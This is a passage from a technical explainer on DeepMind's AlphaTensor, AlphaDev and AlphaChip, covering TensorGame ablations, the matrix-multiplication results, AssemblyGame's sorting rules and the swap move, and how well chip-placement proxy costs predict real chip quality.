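| Repeated training on its best games | 52 |
| Its particular way of predicting the range of scores | 52 |

The first removal, that of the practice problems, is the most informative. AlphaTensor still had its tree search, specialized network and changes of basis, and it still learned from its own games as AlphaZero does, but it found nothing better than the school method's 64 multiplications. In chess and Go, a random player finishes games and sometimes wins, so AlphaZero can learn from those wins. In TensorGame, a player choosing at random from 10^33 moves will practically never clear the board. The practice problems probably helped so much because they gave the network examples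 of success.

A network that trained only on the practice problems and then guided the search got to 60 multiplications, so training on AlphaTensor's own games removed the other 11. The practice problems and the changes of basis also mattered.

The supplement gives one number per row and no measure of variation between runs, so the difference between 52 and 53 may not mean much. The experiment also didn't test the trained network by itself, without the tree search, or a plain AlphaZero, with all the additions removed at once.

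Training AlphaTensor took a lot of computing power. Fawzi and colleagues used 64 TPU cores to update the network, while 1,600 copies of the program played games on other TPUs. A run took about a week and 600,000 updates, each on 2,048 examples, for a total of about 1.2 billion examples. The program ran 200 simulations per move early in training and 800 later. In each new state, the network generated 32 candidate moves for the search.

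### The algorithms it found

AlphaTensor matched or improved on the lowest number of multiplications known at the time for every matrix size up to 5 × 5. The table compares some of the results.

| Problem | Arithmetic | School method | Best known before | AlphaTensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 2 | Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 | Ordinary | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 × 4 | Ordinary | 64 | 49 | 49 |
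| 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 4 × 5 times 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |

In the first two rows, AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and one that Julian Laderman published in 1976. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats these results as a check that AlphaTensor works on problems with known answers. The check is reasonable because AlphaTensor had not trained on either algorithm.

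The improvement from 49 to 47 multiplications is small for a single 4 × 4 product but grows when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks five times. Multiplying two such matrices takes about 1.07 billion multiplications with the school method, 49^5 (about 282 million) with two-level Strassen, and 47^5 (about 229 million) with AlphaTensor's method, which is 19% fewer than Strassen.

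The number of multiplications needed to multiply two N × N matrices grows as N^3 with the school method, N^2.81 with Strassen's and N^2.778 with AlphaTensor's 47-step method. By 2022, theorists had lowered the exponent to about 2.373, but their methods save work only for astronomically large matrices. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports OpenAI's claim that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, which independent mathematicians have yet to confirm. AlphaTensor searched for explicit algorithms for small matrices, which is a different problem from finding the lowest exponent.

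The 47-step method works only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so any unwanted product that appears twice cancels. In ordinary arithmetic, the two copies cancel only if they have opposite signs. Fawzi and colleagues tried to adapt their 47-step algorithms to ordinary arithmetic by changing some of the 1s to −1s. They used a SAT solver, a program that can prove that no combination of choices meets a set of conditions, and it proved that no choice of signs would work for these algorithms or for the 96-step algorithms for 5 × 5 matrices. This doesn't rule out a different 47-step algorithm for ordinary arithmetic.

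The 76-step algorithm has no such restriction. Its coefficients are whole numbers, and an identity that holds for whole numbers also holds modulo 2 and in the other number systems that mathematicians use for matrices.

The team also combined AlphaTensor's algorithms to improve the multiplication counts for more than 70 larger problems, with dimensions up to 12. For 9 × 9 matrices, they used an AlphaTensor algorithm that multiplies a 2 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 3 matrix in 15 steps, with blocks as the entries. Nine of the steps multiply a 6 × 3 block by a 3 × 3 block, at 40 multiplications each. Rows of zeros reduce the other six steps to 3 × 3 products, at 23 each. The total is 9 × 40 + 6 × 23 = 498 multiplications. This stage did not use TensorGame. People devised the method of combination, and a program tried the possible arrangements.

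In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not reduce the number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices below 49, but it found many new ways to reach 49. Before then, the only known method with 49 multiplications was Strassen's applied twice. AlphaTensor produced more than 50,000 such algorithms, though many might have been the same algorithm in different coordinates. The team calculated quantities that stay the same under every change of coordinates, so algorithms with different values must be distinct. This proved that at least 14,235 of them are distinct. For 2 × 2 matrices, by contrast, mathematicians have proved that every method with seven multiplications is a version of Strassen's.

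The new algorithms also differ in practical ways. They have between 455 and 636 non-zero coefficients, and fewer usually means fewer additions. One algorithm has slightly better limits on rounding error than Strassen's method applied twice, though the reward did not account for rounding. Many others are worse, some several times worse on one of the two measures of rounding error. This variety is useful for choosing an algorithm by something other than its number of multiplications.

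### The list of allowed coefficients

One main limitation of AlphaTensor, according to Fawzi and colleagues, is that people have to choose the allowed coefficients in advance. The search may therefore miss an efficient algorithm that needs a coefficient outside that set.

Changes of basis partly get around this. Suppose a player working with p = a1 + a2 and q = a2 chooses the combination 2p + 2q. Both coefficients are on the list, but in the original coordinates the combination is 2a1 + 4a2, which includes a 4 that is not on the list. Some of AlphaTensor's 49-step algorithms contain coefficients of −3 and −4, which it could not have chosen directly. However, the team used only changes of basis that turn whole numbers into whole numbers, so AlphaTensor still could not produce fractional coefficients.

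A longer list would make the game harder. Adding 1/2 and −1/2 would raise the number of possible moves for 4 × 4 matrices from 5^48 to 7^48, about 10 million times as many. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that a future version could search for the list, but they did not try this.

Limiting the coefficients to a short list of whole numbers also has advantages. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), a paper on a different way of searching for these algorithms, notes that the coefficients matter in practice as well as the number of multiplications. For example, an algorithm that uses 1/2 can't work modulo 2, where doubling any number gives 0.

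Restricting AlphaTensor to a list of whole-number coefficients excluded at least one better method for 4 × 4 matrices. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system that searches by rewriting programs, found an algorithm with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers and also works on blocks. An algorithm with 48 multiplications and whole-number coefficients may still exist, even though AlphaTensor didn't find one.

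## Sorting code as a game

AlphaDev plays AssemblyGame, in which the player builds a sorting routine one processor instruction at a time and tries to make it correct and fast. The result is a program, whereas a win in TensorGame is a formula that somebody still has to turn into one. AssemblyGame has far fewer possible moves than TensorGame, but its score can depend on how long real processors take to run the code.

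### Instructions and registers

A processor does most of its work in *registers*, a small number of storage slots that it can reach faster than main memory. To sort three numbers, a program copies them from memory into registers, rearranges them and copies them back. AlphaDev writes programs for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, using only a few kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Effect |
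| --- | --- |
| Move | Copies a value from one place to another |
| Compare | Compares two values and records the result in a *flag* |
| Conditional move | Copies a value only if the flag shows a chosen result, such as "less" |
| Conditional jump | Continues from another point in the program if the flag shows a chosen result |

A *fixed sort* always receives the same number of items. A *variable sort* receives any number up to a limit, so it has to check how many there are and jump to different code depending on the result. Jumps can be slow because a modern processor predicts which way a jump will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. A fixed sort can avoid jumps by using conditional moves.

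The best human-written fixed sorts are *sorting networks*, which make the same comparisons in the same order whatever the numbers are. A network for three items compares the second and third, then the first and third, then the first and second, swapping each pair that is in the wrong order. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 3, 1, 2, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3.

On x86, each of these steps takes four instructions. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explain that a conditional move overwrites one of its two registers. So the program copies one value to a spare register, compares the pair, and then uses two conditional moves to put the smaller value in one register and the larger in the other. Without the copy, the first conditional move could overwrite a value before the second one uses it.

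This explains the lengths of the human benchmarks. Sorting three items takes three steps of four instructions each, plus six instructions to load and store the items, for a total of 18. The best networks for four and five items have five and nine steps, which gives totals of 28 and 46 instructions.

### The rules of AssemblyGame

AlphaDev observes the program it has written so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. One part of its neural network, a transformer (the design behind language models), reads the list of instructions. A second, simpler part reads the register and memory contents, so the network doesn't have to infer what the instructions did.

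Each action appends one instruction to the end of the program. AlphaDev can't edit earlier lines, and the game ends after a limited number of moves.

Each move has few choices. In Ullrich and Hack's simplified version of the problem, which leaves out loading and storing, a program for sorting three items has four registers and four kinds of instruction, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible instructions. The search can therefore give each one a branch, as in chess. The problem is hard because these instructions can be combined into about 10^20 different 11-instruction programs.

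Mankowitz and colleagues reduced the choices further with six pruning rules.

| Rule | What it removes |
| --- | --- |
| Read memory locations in increasing order | Programs that differ only in the order in which they load the items |
| Start using registers in increasing order | Programs that differ only in which register has which name |
| Never compare or conditionally move to a memory location | Instructions that the team classed as illegal |
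| Read and write each memory location only once | Repeated loading and storing |
| Never use a register before putting a value in it | Instructions that act on meaningless leftover values |
| Never make two comparisons in a row | Comparisons whose result the next one overwrites before anything uses it |

The second rule removes a lot of duplication. A program that uses four interchangeable registers has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 versions that do exactly the same thing, and the rule keeps only one.

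Mankowitz and colleagues don't seem to have applied every rule to every program. One of the 17-instruction sorts in their supplement loads the third item twice and the first item last, which breaks two of the rules. They may have relaxed the rules for some runs or rearranged the program afterwards.

### Checking that a program sorts

The reward has two parts, one for correctness and one for speed. According to Mankowitz and Michi, AlphaDev runs its program on the test inputs after every move and compares the output with the correctly sorted list, so it gets feedback on correctness while it is still writing the program.

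Testing can prove that the fixed sorts are correct, which it usually can't do for a program. These sorts only compare and copy their inputs, so their behavior depends only on the relative order of the items. A program treats 3, 1, 2 exactly as it treats 900, 5, 70. Three items can come in 13 orders: six with no ties, six with one tied pair and one with all three items equal. A program that correctly sorts one example of each order will sort any three numbers.

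The number of orders grows quickly, from 75 for four items to 541 for five and 4,683 for six. At six items, checking them slowed training considerably. By the *zero-one principle*, an ordinary sorting network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort every list of numbers. Testing only those lists would reduce the number of tests for eight items from 545,835 to 256.

However, the principle fails for assembly programs. The supplement gives a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four 0s and 1s but can't sort 4, 3, 2, 1. This program is two instructions shorter than the best correct one. If the team had used the shortcut unchanged, AlphaDev could have found this incorrect program and received a high score for it.

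Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the principle does hold if conditional moves meet an extra condition, which the program can check using only 0s and 1s. They then banned moves that break the condition. This made checking fast enough for sorts of six to eight items to be practical, but it may have ruled out some shorter programs.

### Measuring speed

The team based the speed part of the reward on either the program's length or its measured running time. Counting instructions is instant and exact, but useful only if shorter programs run faster.

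Mankowitz and colleagues tested this by generating correct sorting programs of different lengths, timing them and calculating the correlation between length and running time. A correlation of 1 means running time rises in a straight line with length, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a negative value means longer programs tend to be faster.

| Sort | Correlation between length and running time |
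| --- | --- |
| Fixed, 3 items | 1.00 |
| Fixed, 4 items | 1.00 |
| Fixed, 5 items | 0.98 |
| Variable, up to 3 items | 0.65 |
| Variable, up to 4 items | −0.02 |
| Variable, up to 5 items | −0.68 |

A fixed sort without jumps runs every instruction every time, so an extra instruction usually makes it slower. A variable sort skips parts of its code, so adding a separate section for lists of two items can let those lists finish sooner, even though it makes the program longer.

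The team therefore based the reward on length for fixed sorts and on measured running time for the fastest variable sorts. Each running time is the fifth percentile of repeated measurements. A service on separate machines takes these measurements by reading the processor's clock-cycle counter.

This reward depends on a physical measurement, the program's running time. Running time cannot be computed exactly from the rules of the game, as the score in chess or TensorGame can, and the faster of two programs on one type of processor may be the slower on another. The simulator is still exact because each instruction has a fixed effect on the registers. During the search, AlphaDev uses the latency head's predictions instead of measurements.

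### The swap move

AlphaDev's 17-instruction sort for three items saves one instruction by replacing the last two steps of the sorting network with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the *AlphaDev swap move*.

Call the items A, B and C after the first step, which has already put the second and third in order, so that B ≤ C. The second step compares A with C. The larger of the two is the largest item overall and goes in third place. The third step compares the smaller one, min(A, C), with B. The outputs of the two steps are:

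first place: min(A, B, C)

second place: max(min(A, C), B)

third place: max(A, C)

Since B ≤ C, min(A, B, C) always equals min(A, B). AlphaDev's version computes min(A, B) and leaves the other two outputs unchanged.

This saves an instruction because of how x86 handles registers. In the standard program, the third step copies min(A, C) to a spare register so that one copy can become the smaller output and the other the larger. Another register still contains A from before the second step. If the first output needs only A and B, the program can use that A and skip the copy.

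AlphaDev's replacement for the original two steps works only because B ≤ C is guaranteed. The table compares the two versions for every order of 1, 2 and 3.

| A, B, C | B ≤ C? | Original two steps | Swap move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | No | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | No | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
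| 3, 2, 1 | No | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

Without the guarantee, the original steps can leave the list unsorted, but they never lose an item. In the last two rows, the swap move loses the 1 and writes the 2 twice, so a programmer who used it on its own could corrupt data.

The programmer Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, ran into this problem soon after the announcement. She copied the published fragment, ran it on 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. The formulas above sort that input correctly, so she had probably reversed the comparisons when copying it. But she was right that the fragment isn't a complete sorting routine. The version in the C++ library has a comment with the requirement that the second and third items already be in order.

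The *AlphaDev copy move* saves one instruction in a similar way. It applies to a group of four items within a network for eight, where earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C). The original code computes max(B, min(A, C, D)). Since D is never smaller than both A and C, AlphaDev leaves it out and computes max(B, min(A, C)).

### Results

AlphaDev learned to write these programs without seeing any existing sorting code. Training took at most two days, with up to 16 TPU cores updating the network and up to 512 copies of AlphaDev playing the game. The first table gives the results when the reward was program length.

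| Sort | Human benchmark (instructions) | AlphaDev (instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 3 items | 18 | 17 |
| Fixed, 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Fixed, 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Variable, up to 3 items | 33 | 21 |
| Variable, up to 4 items | 66 | 37 |
| Variable, up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

The tie at four items may be unavoidable. Ullrich and Hack proved by exhaustive search that sorting four items takes at least 20 instructions, not counting the eight for loading and storing. Their proof covers only programs that use one spare register and the same basic kinds of instruction as AlphaDev's fixed sorts, so a program with more registers or other instructions could be shorter.

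The savings are much larger for variable sorts, partly because the human benchmark is wasteful. It checks the number of items and then calls a separate sorting network for that number. For lists of up to four items, AlphaDev found a program that uses mostly the same code for three items as for four. If there are more than two items, it sorts the first three immediately. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified four-item sort that only has to put the last item in its place.

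For the second table, the team trained AlphaDev on measured running time and then timed the finished programs on 100 machines.

| Variable sort | Human benchmark (running time) | AlphaDev (running time) | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 items | 246,040 | 236,498 | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 items | 294,963 | 279,339 | 5.3% |
| Up to 5 items | 331,198 | 312,079 | 5.8% |

The paper gives no unit for these times. The counter measures clock cycles and each measurement covers 10,000 lists, so the times probably correspond to about 24 to 33 cycles per list. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow and don't overlap, so measurement noise probably doesn't explain the differences. For the largest variable sort, one program was 45% shorter, but a separate program was only about 6% faster, which is another reason not to treat instruction counts as a measure of speed.

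For six, seven and eight items, a variant of AlphaDev saved three, two and one instructions, respectively. This variant used a different neural network and replaced the exact simulator with MuZero's learned model to make the search faster. The team also gave it correct but inefficient sorting programs to learn from, which the main system did not have.

### How new the algorithms are

Mankowitz and Michi compare the swap and copy moves to AlphaGo's "move 37", a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert observers but turned out to be strong. Tunney describes the swap move more modestly. She lists an 18-instruction sort and crosses out one line, a copy from one register to another. The program still gives the right answer without it. She isn't surprised that programmers missed this for decades, because the line looks useful.

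She also points out that the saving depends on the processor. ARM processors, which most phones use, have an instruction that chooses between two registers and writes the result to a third. Nothing gets overwritten, so a program doesn't need the protective copies, and the swap move has none to remove. Textbooks usually measure a sorting method by its number of comparisons, which is still three. By that standard, AlphaDev's fixed sort for three items is a better x86 program for a known method.

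But Ullrich and Hack note that standard compiler techniques for removing unnecessary copies can't remove this one. The copy contains min(A, C) and the leftover register contains A, and these often differ. Replacing one with the other is safe only because of what the first comparison established about B and C. The shortened program also no longer ends with a compare-and-swap step, so someone who built programs only from such steps would never have found it.

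The four-item variable sort is more plausibly a new algorithm, since it changes which operations the program performs and when. Inserting one item into an already sorted list is an old idea, the basis of insertion sort. AlphaDev contributed an efficient way to combine that step with a three-item sort.

Other critics questioned whether the results were the best possible. Mankowitz and colleagues had tried every program with fewer than 17 instructions for sorting three items and concluded that none works. Within weeks of publication, Neri (2023) gave two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

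The first program has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two items in order and compares the larger one with the third. If the third is smaller, the program swaps them and repeats the loop. The loop shortens the code because the program can run the same instructions twice, but it does not make the program faster.

The second program has 15 instructions and no jumps. It compares each pair of items once and combines the three yes-or-no results into a number, which it uses to look up each item's destination in a small table. For the list 3, 1, 2, the program checks whether the second item is smaller than the first (yes), the third smaller than the second (no), and the third smaller than the first (yes). The table entries for "yes, no, yes" send the first item to third place, the second to first place and the third to second place.

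Neither program contradicts the exhaustive search if the claim covers only AssemblyGame. The first program needs a jump, which AlphaDev's fixed sorts don't use, and the second needs arithmetic instructions and a lookup table. The mistake was to state the result for all programs when it applied only to those the game allows. The same limit applies to Ullrich and Hack's proof for four items.

Neri also wrote a simple C++ version of the three-item sort that two recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. He timed both on random orderings, and AlphaDev's version took 6 to 29% longer, depending on the compiler and processor. These are one researcher's measurements on a few machines, but they show that the shorter of two similar programs can be slower, despite the near-perfect correlation between length and running time.

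One reason is that the instruction AlphaDev removed uses very little of the processor's resources. As Ullrich and Hack explain, a modern x86 processor can usually copy between registers by updating its internal record of which register is which, without using its calculating circuits. The copy still takes up space in the instruction cache and some decoding capacity. A reward that counts every instruction equally rises as much when this copy is removed as when a comparison is removed.

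The short routines' effect on longer lists is harder to determine because it depends on the rest of the sorting program. Tunney translated them into C and used them inside her own sorting function, which handled 255 megabytes per second on her computer. When she removed the special routines for two to five items, the speed rose to 275 megabytes per second. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, got a better result when they added AlphaDev's routines to quicksort, a standard method for long lists. Their version ran 1.5 times as fast as classical quicksort on already sorted lists of 10,000 items. Neither test compares AlphaDev's routines with the older networks in the same program, so neither can show how much the swap move helps.

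The strongest evidence that the game limited AlphaDev comes from *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a technical report by the software company mimicry. Its engineers calculated each item's destination instead of moving items step by step, and they used a wider range of x86 instructions than AlphaDev did. Some of these, known as SIMD instructions, act on several numbers at once. With them, the company sorted four items in 12 instructions and an average of 1.09 nanoseconds, compared with 28 instructions and 2.62 nanoseconds for AlphaDev's program. With ordinary instructions and numbers that can be negative, its four-item sort ranged from 10% slower than AlphaDev's to 24% faster, depending on the processor. The company made these measurements itself, but it published the code.

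mimicry argues that AlphaDev's compare, move and conditional-move instructions restricted it to algorithms that move individual items after comparing them. On this view, a better search of the same game could not have found the faster programs. The company suggests that AlphaDev might have found something similar in a game that allowed it, but did not test this. A wider choice of instructions would also have made the search harder. In the simplified three-item problem, doubling the 64 choices at each step would multiply the number of 11-instruction programs by 2,048.

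## Chip layout as a game

AlphaChip plays on an empty rectangle that represents part of a chip. It places the large components one at a time, then another program places the small ones. AlphaChip receives a single score at the end. A cleared board in TensorGame proves that an algorithm is correct, and AssemblyGame can test a short sorting program on every order of its inputs. Chip layout has no equivalent check that is fast enough for training, so AlphaChip's score only estimates the results that slower industrial software would give.

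### Components and wires

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing unit, and lay out each one separately. A block's *netlist* describes its components and the wires between them. Most components are *standard cells*, tiny logic gates that, for example, check whether two signals are both on. The rest are *macros*, which are far larger and mostly contain memory. Mirhoseini and colleagues worked with blocks that had up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells.

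Standard cells take up so little space that software can treat them as points and calculate good positions for them. This doesn't work for macros, which are large enough to obstruct each other and the wires. According to *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024), a badly placed macro in the middle of a block can lengthen the wires, crowd them together and slow signals.

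The goals also conflict. Moving connected components closer together shortens the wires, but it can also route more wires through an area than will fit. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* notes that the problem is NP-hard, like finding the rank of a tensor.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compare the number of possible layouts, more than 10^2,500, with the roughly 10^360 states of Go. The layout figure is 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), the number of ways to arrange 1,000 clusters of components on 1,000 grid cells.

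These figures are a poor guide to which problem is harder. A list of 1,000 different numbers also has 1,000! possible orders, but a computer can sort it almost instantly because each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining orders. In addition, a layout only has to be good enough, and many layouts may be, whereas a Go player has to beat an opponent.

The count of 10^2,500 also includes placements that AlphaChip doesn't decide, because AlphaChip places only the macros. Ariane, an open-source processor that the team used as a test, has 133 macros. On a grid of 30 × 30 cells, there are at most 900^133 ways to place them, or about 10^393, which is much closer to the figure for Go.

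In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by randomly swapping macros of the same size in AlphaChip's finished layouts. Exact positions mattered much more in some designs than in others. The swaps lengthened the wires by 16% for Ariane and by 34% for BlackParrot, a larger open-source processor with 220 macros. For a third design, with 324 macros, the industrial software failed on every shuffled layout.

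### One episode

Before the first move, a program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid. The grid can have up to 128 rows and 128 columns, but typically has about 30 of each. AlphaChip receives the macros in a fixed order, from largest to smallest, because a large macro placed late might not fit. For macros of the same size, the order follows the connections in the netlist, which can help the network learn to put connected macros close together.

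On each move, the policy network receives the netlist, the positions of the macros already on the grid, the macro to place next, and general facts about the block, such as its number of wires. It outputs a probability for each grid cell. A *mask*, which is a grid of 1s and 0s, then removes the illegal choices. It has a 0 wherever the macro would overlap another one, cover a reserved area or push the density of a grid cell above 0.6.

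The program multiplies the probabilities by the mask, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. Suppose the network gives four grid cells probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mask rules out the first and last. The other two go from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the program picks one of them at random with these new probabilities.

Because of the mask, AlphaChip doesn't have to learn which moves are illegal. But the mask checks only the current move, so AlphaChip can still place early macros where they leave no legal position for a later one. Google's released code gives a fixed penalty when this happens.

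After the last macro is placed, a *force-directed* program places the clusters of standard cells as if the wires were springs. In the released code, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, the clusters start at the center of the block. Connected components pull on each other with a force that grows with distance, and overlapping ones push each other apart. The program moves the clusters a little at a time in the direction of these forces and then calculates the reward.

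Every move before the last has a reward of zero. For Ariane, the player therefore gets one number as feedback on 133 choices and can't tell from it which of them were bad. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* proposes a different game, in which the player adjusts the macros in an existing layout. The player can then see where everything is and gets more precise rewards.

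### Decisions made outside the game

AlphaChip decides only which grid cell each macro goes in. The table shows who or what made the other decisions when Google used it in designing a TPU.

| Decision | Made by |
| --- | --- |
| What the block should do | Engineers |
| Netlist | Industrial software, working from the engineers' description |
| Clusters of standard cells | hMETIS, a program that tries to cut as few connections as possible |
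| Number of rows and columns | A program that looks for the grid with the least wasted space |
| Order of the macros | A fixed rule |
| Weights in the reward | Engineers |
| **Grid cell for each macro** | **AlphaChip** |
| Rough positions of the clusters | The force-directed program |
| Exact alignment of the macros | A program that moves each macro to the nearest point on the power grid |
| Final positions of the standard cells | Industrial software |
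| Detailed wiring | An outside company |

AlphaChip also didn't choose whether to flip a macro over. In the first production run, Google made that choice with simulated annealing, a classical search that makes random changes and accepts worse results less and less often. This shortened the wires by another 1% on average. The team later replaced the annealing with a simpler program that takes a few minutes.

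Cheng and colleagues found another outside contribution, which the *Nature* paper doesn't mention. The released code takes a netlist in which every component already has a position, and it uses these positions to form the clusters. To test whether the positions mattered, they ran AlphaChip on Ariane starting from an industrial program's layout, then with all the components placed at a single point, trying three different points. The run that started from the industrial layout needed 7 to 10% less wire than the others.

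If no layout meets the requirements, a human designer can ask the engineers who wrote the block's logic to change it. AlphaChip has no action for this, so it can only look for the best layout of the netlist it is given.

### How the reward estimates quality

The reward in the *Nature* paper is

R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where λ and γ are weights that people choose. The quantity in brackets is the proxy cost, so a lower proxy cost means a higher reward.

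The program estimates *wirelength* by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that encloses all the components a wire connects. If a wire connects points at (2, 3), (5, 7) and (4, 1), the rectangle is 3 units wide and 6 high. The paper's formula adds 1 to each, which gives 4 + 7 = 11. A wire that connects many points usually needs to be longer, so the formula scales up the estimate for such wires. The formula also treats every wire that leaves a cluster as if it started at the cluster's center.

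To measure *congestion*, the program draws a simple route for each wire and calculates how much of each grid cell's horizontal and vertical wiring space is used. Cheng and colleagues found that the released code uses an L-shaped route for a wire between two grid cells and ignores wires that stay within one cell. Macros also add to congestion because they use some of the wiring space above them. The paper defines the congestion term as the average of the most crowded 10% of grid cells, but the code averages the top 5% of values. An average over the whole block could hide crowded areas, because empty areas would offset them.

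The *density* term measures how tightly components fill the grid. The code computes it as the average density of the fullest 10% of grid cells. The preprint used density only in the mask, while the *Nature* paper used it in both the mask and the reward.

The weights affect which layout scores best. The *Nature* paper sets both λ and γ to 0.01, but the released code sets λ to 0.5 and γ to 1, and Google engineers advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5 for both. Mirhoseini and colleagues tested several values of λ, the weight on congestion, on one TPU block and evaluated the results with industrial software. Raising λ made the wiring less crowded up to a point, but made the wires longer. The best compromise was 0.1, ten times the value in their main experiments.

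### A good score and a good chip

The real goal is a chip that is fast, small and efficient. Industrial software estimates how well a layout meets this goal by placing every standard cell, planning the wiring, and calculating power use, area and timing. At 72 hours per layout, evaluating 10,000 training layouts one after another would take 82 years.

Proxy cost is fast to compute but doesn't include timing or power. Mirhoseini and colleagues chose wirelength partly because it correlates with both, but the correlation is loose. Lengthening one wire by a millimeter and shortening another by the same amount hardly changes total wirelength, but it can make the chip too slow if the longer wire carries a signal that was already barely arriving in time.

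*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* includes a case where the layout with the better proxy cost had the worse final result. It compares a human expert's layout of BlackParrot with one from AlphaChip, which started from Google's released weights and continued training on this design. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | AlphaChip | Human expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
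| Wirelength term | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Congestion term | 1.053 | 1.260 |
| Density term | 0.755 | 1.158 |
| Proxy cost, with both weights at 0.5 | 0.970 | 1.263 |
| Length of wire after full routing | 33.2 m | 25.9 m |
| Power | 4.57 W | 4.47 W |
| Lateness of the slowest signal | 230 ps | 97 ps |

AlphaChip's proxy cost is 23% lower than the human expert's, but its layout needs 28% more wire and slightly more power, and its slowest signal is more than twice as late. (A picosecond, ps, is a trillionth of a second.) The choice of weights partly explains this mismatch. With the *Nature* paper's weights of 0.01, the same three terms would total 0.084 for AlphaChip and 0.078 for the human expert, so the human layout would have the lower proxy cost. AlphaChip would probably have produced a different layout if it had trained with those weights.

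Cheng and colleagues also tested how well proxy cost predicts the final measures across 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the layout with the lower proxy cost always does better on the final measure and 0 if it does better only half the time. The correlation was 0.26 for the length of the finished wiring, so the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wiring in about 63% of pairs. For power and area, the correlation was close to 0.

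All 15 layouts had fairly low proxy costs, so this test doesn't show whether proxy cost can separate good layouts from terrible ones. It probably can, since very long or crowded wires are bad for almost any chip. But late in training, when AlphaChip is choosing between decent layouts, a better score may do very little to predict a better chip. Goldie and colleagues object that this study lacked pre-training and used too little computing power, but both criticisms concern how good AlphaChip's layouts were more than whether the score predicted their quality.

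Improving how layouts are scored might therefore help more than improving the agent that places the components. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that layout quality also depends on factors such as power delivery and the empty space around macros. It proposes replacing the hand-made reward formula with a model trained on human experts' layouts.

### Training on earlier chips

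Most placement programs start from scratch on every block. To benefit from earlier chips, AlphaChip needed a network that could generalize to new netlists.

The researchers first trained a network to predict the score of a finished layout. For this they collected 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks, and labeled each one with its wirelength and congestion. The layouts came from simple policies at different stages of training, so some were nearly random and others were good.

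The network represents each component as a list of 32 numbers, which at first depend only on the component's type, size and position. It then computes a list for each connection from the lists of the two components it joins, and replaces each component's list with the average of its connections' lists. As the network repeats these steps, each component's list also reflects its neighbors' neighbors, and then components further away in the netlist. The procedure is the same for any number of components, so it works on netlists of different sizes.

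After this training, the team removed the final prediction layer and used the rest of the network as an *encoder*, which turns a netlist into numbers for AlphaChip's policy and value networks. Because the encoder was trained to predict proxy costs, it learned to pick out features that matter for the proxy and may miss others that matter for the chip.

The team then used PPO to train the policy on sets of 2, 5 and 20 blocks. This *pre-training* took 48 hours on the largest set, with one graphics processor per block. Further training on a new block is called *fine-tuning*.

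Training on more blocks gave lower proxy costs on a block that wasn't in the training set, both before fine-tuning and after the same number of hours of fine-tuning. With only two training blocks, the policy soon began to *overfit*, meaning it kept improving on those two while getting worse on the new one. Overfitting took much longer to start with 20 training blocks.

Pre-training also saved time. On four TPU blocks and Ariane, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave better scores than 24 hours of training from scratch. On Ariane, the pre-trained policy settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) reports that this policy put Ariane's macros near the edges from the start, leaving an open space in the middle for the standard cells. The policy without pre-training had to learn this arrangement during training.

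These results are good evidence that the weights can transfer from one block to another, but weaker evidence that pre-training leads to better chips. As *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* points out, the *Nature* paper shows the benefits of pre-training only in training time and proxy cost, not in power, timing or area. The assessment also quotes a 2022 document from Google's code release, which says that training from scratch on Ariane gave results at least as good as the *Nature* paper's fine-tuned ones.

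The transfer is limited even among chips. Google later released weights from training on 20 TPU blocks, but its researchers advise users to pre-train on their own kinds of blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

### Results on five TPU blocks

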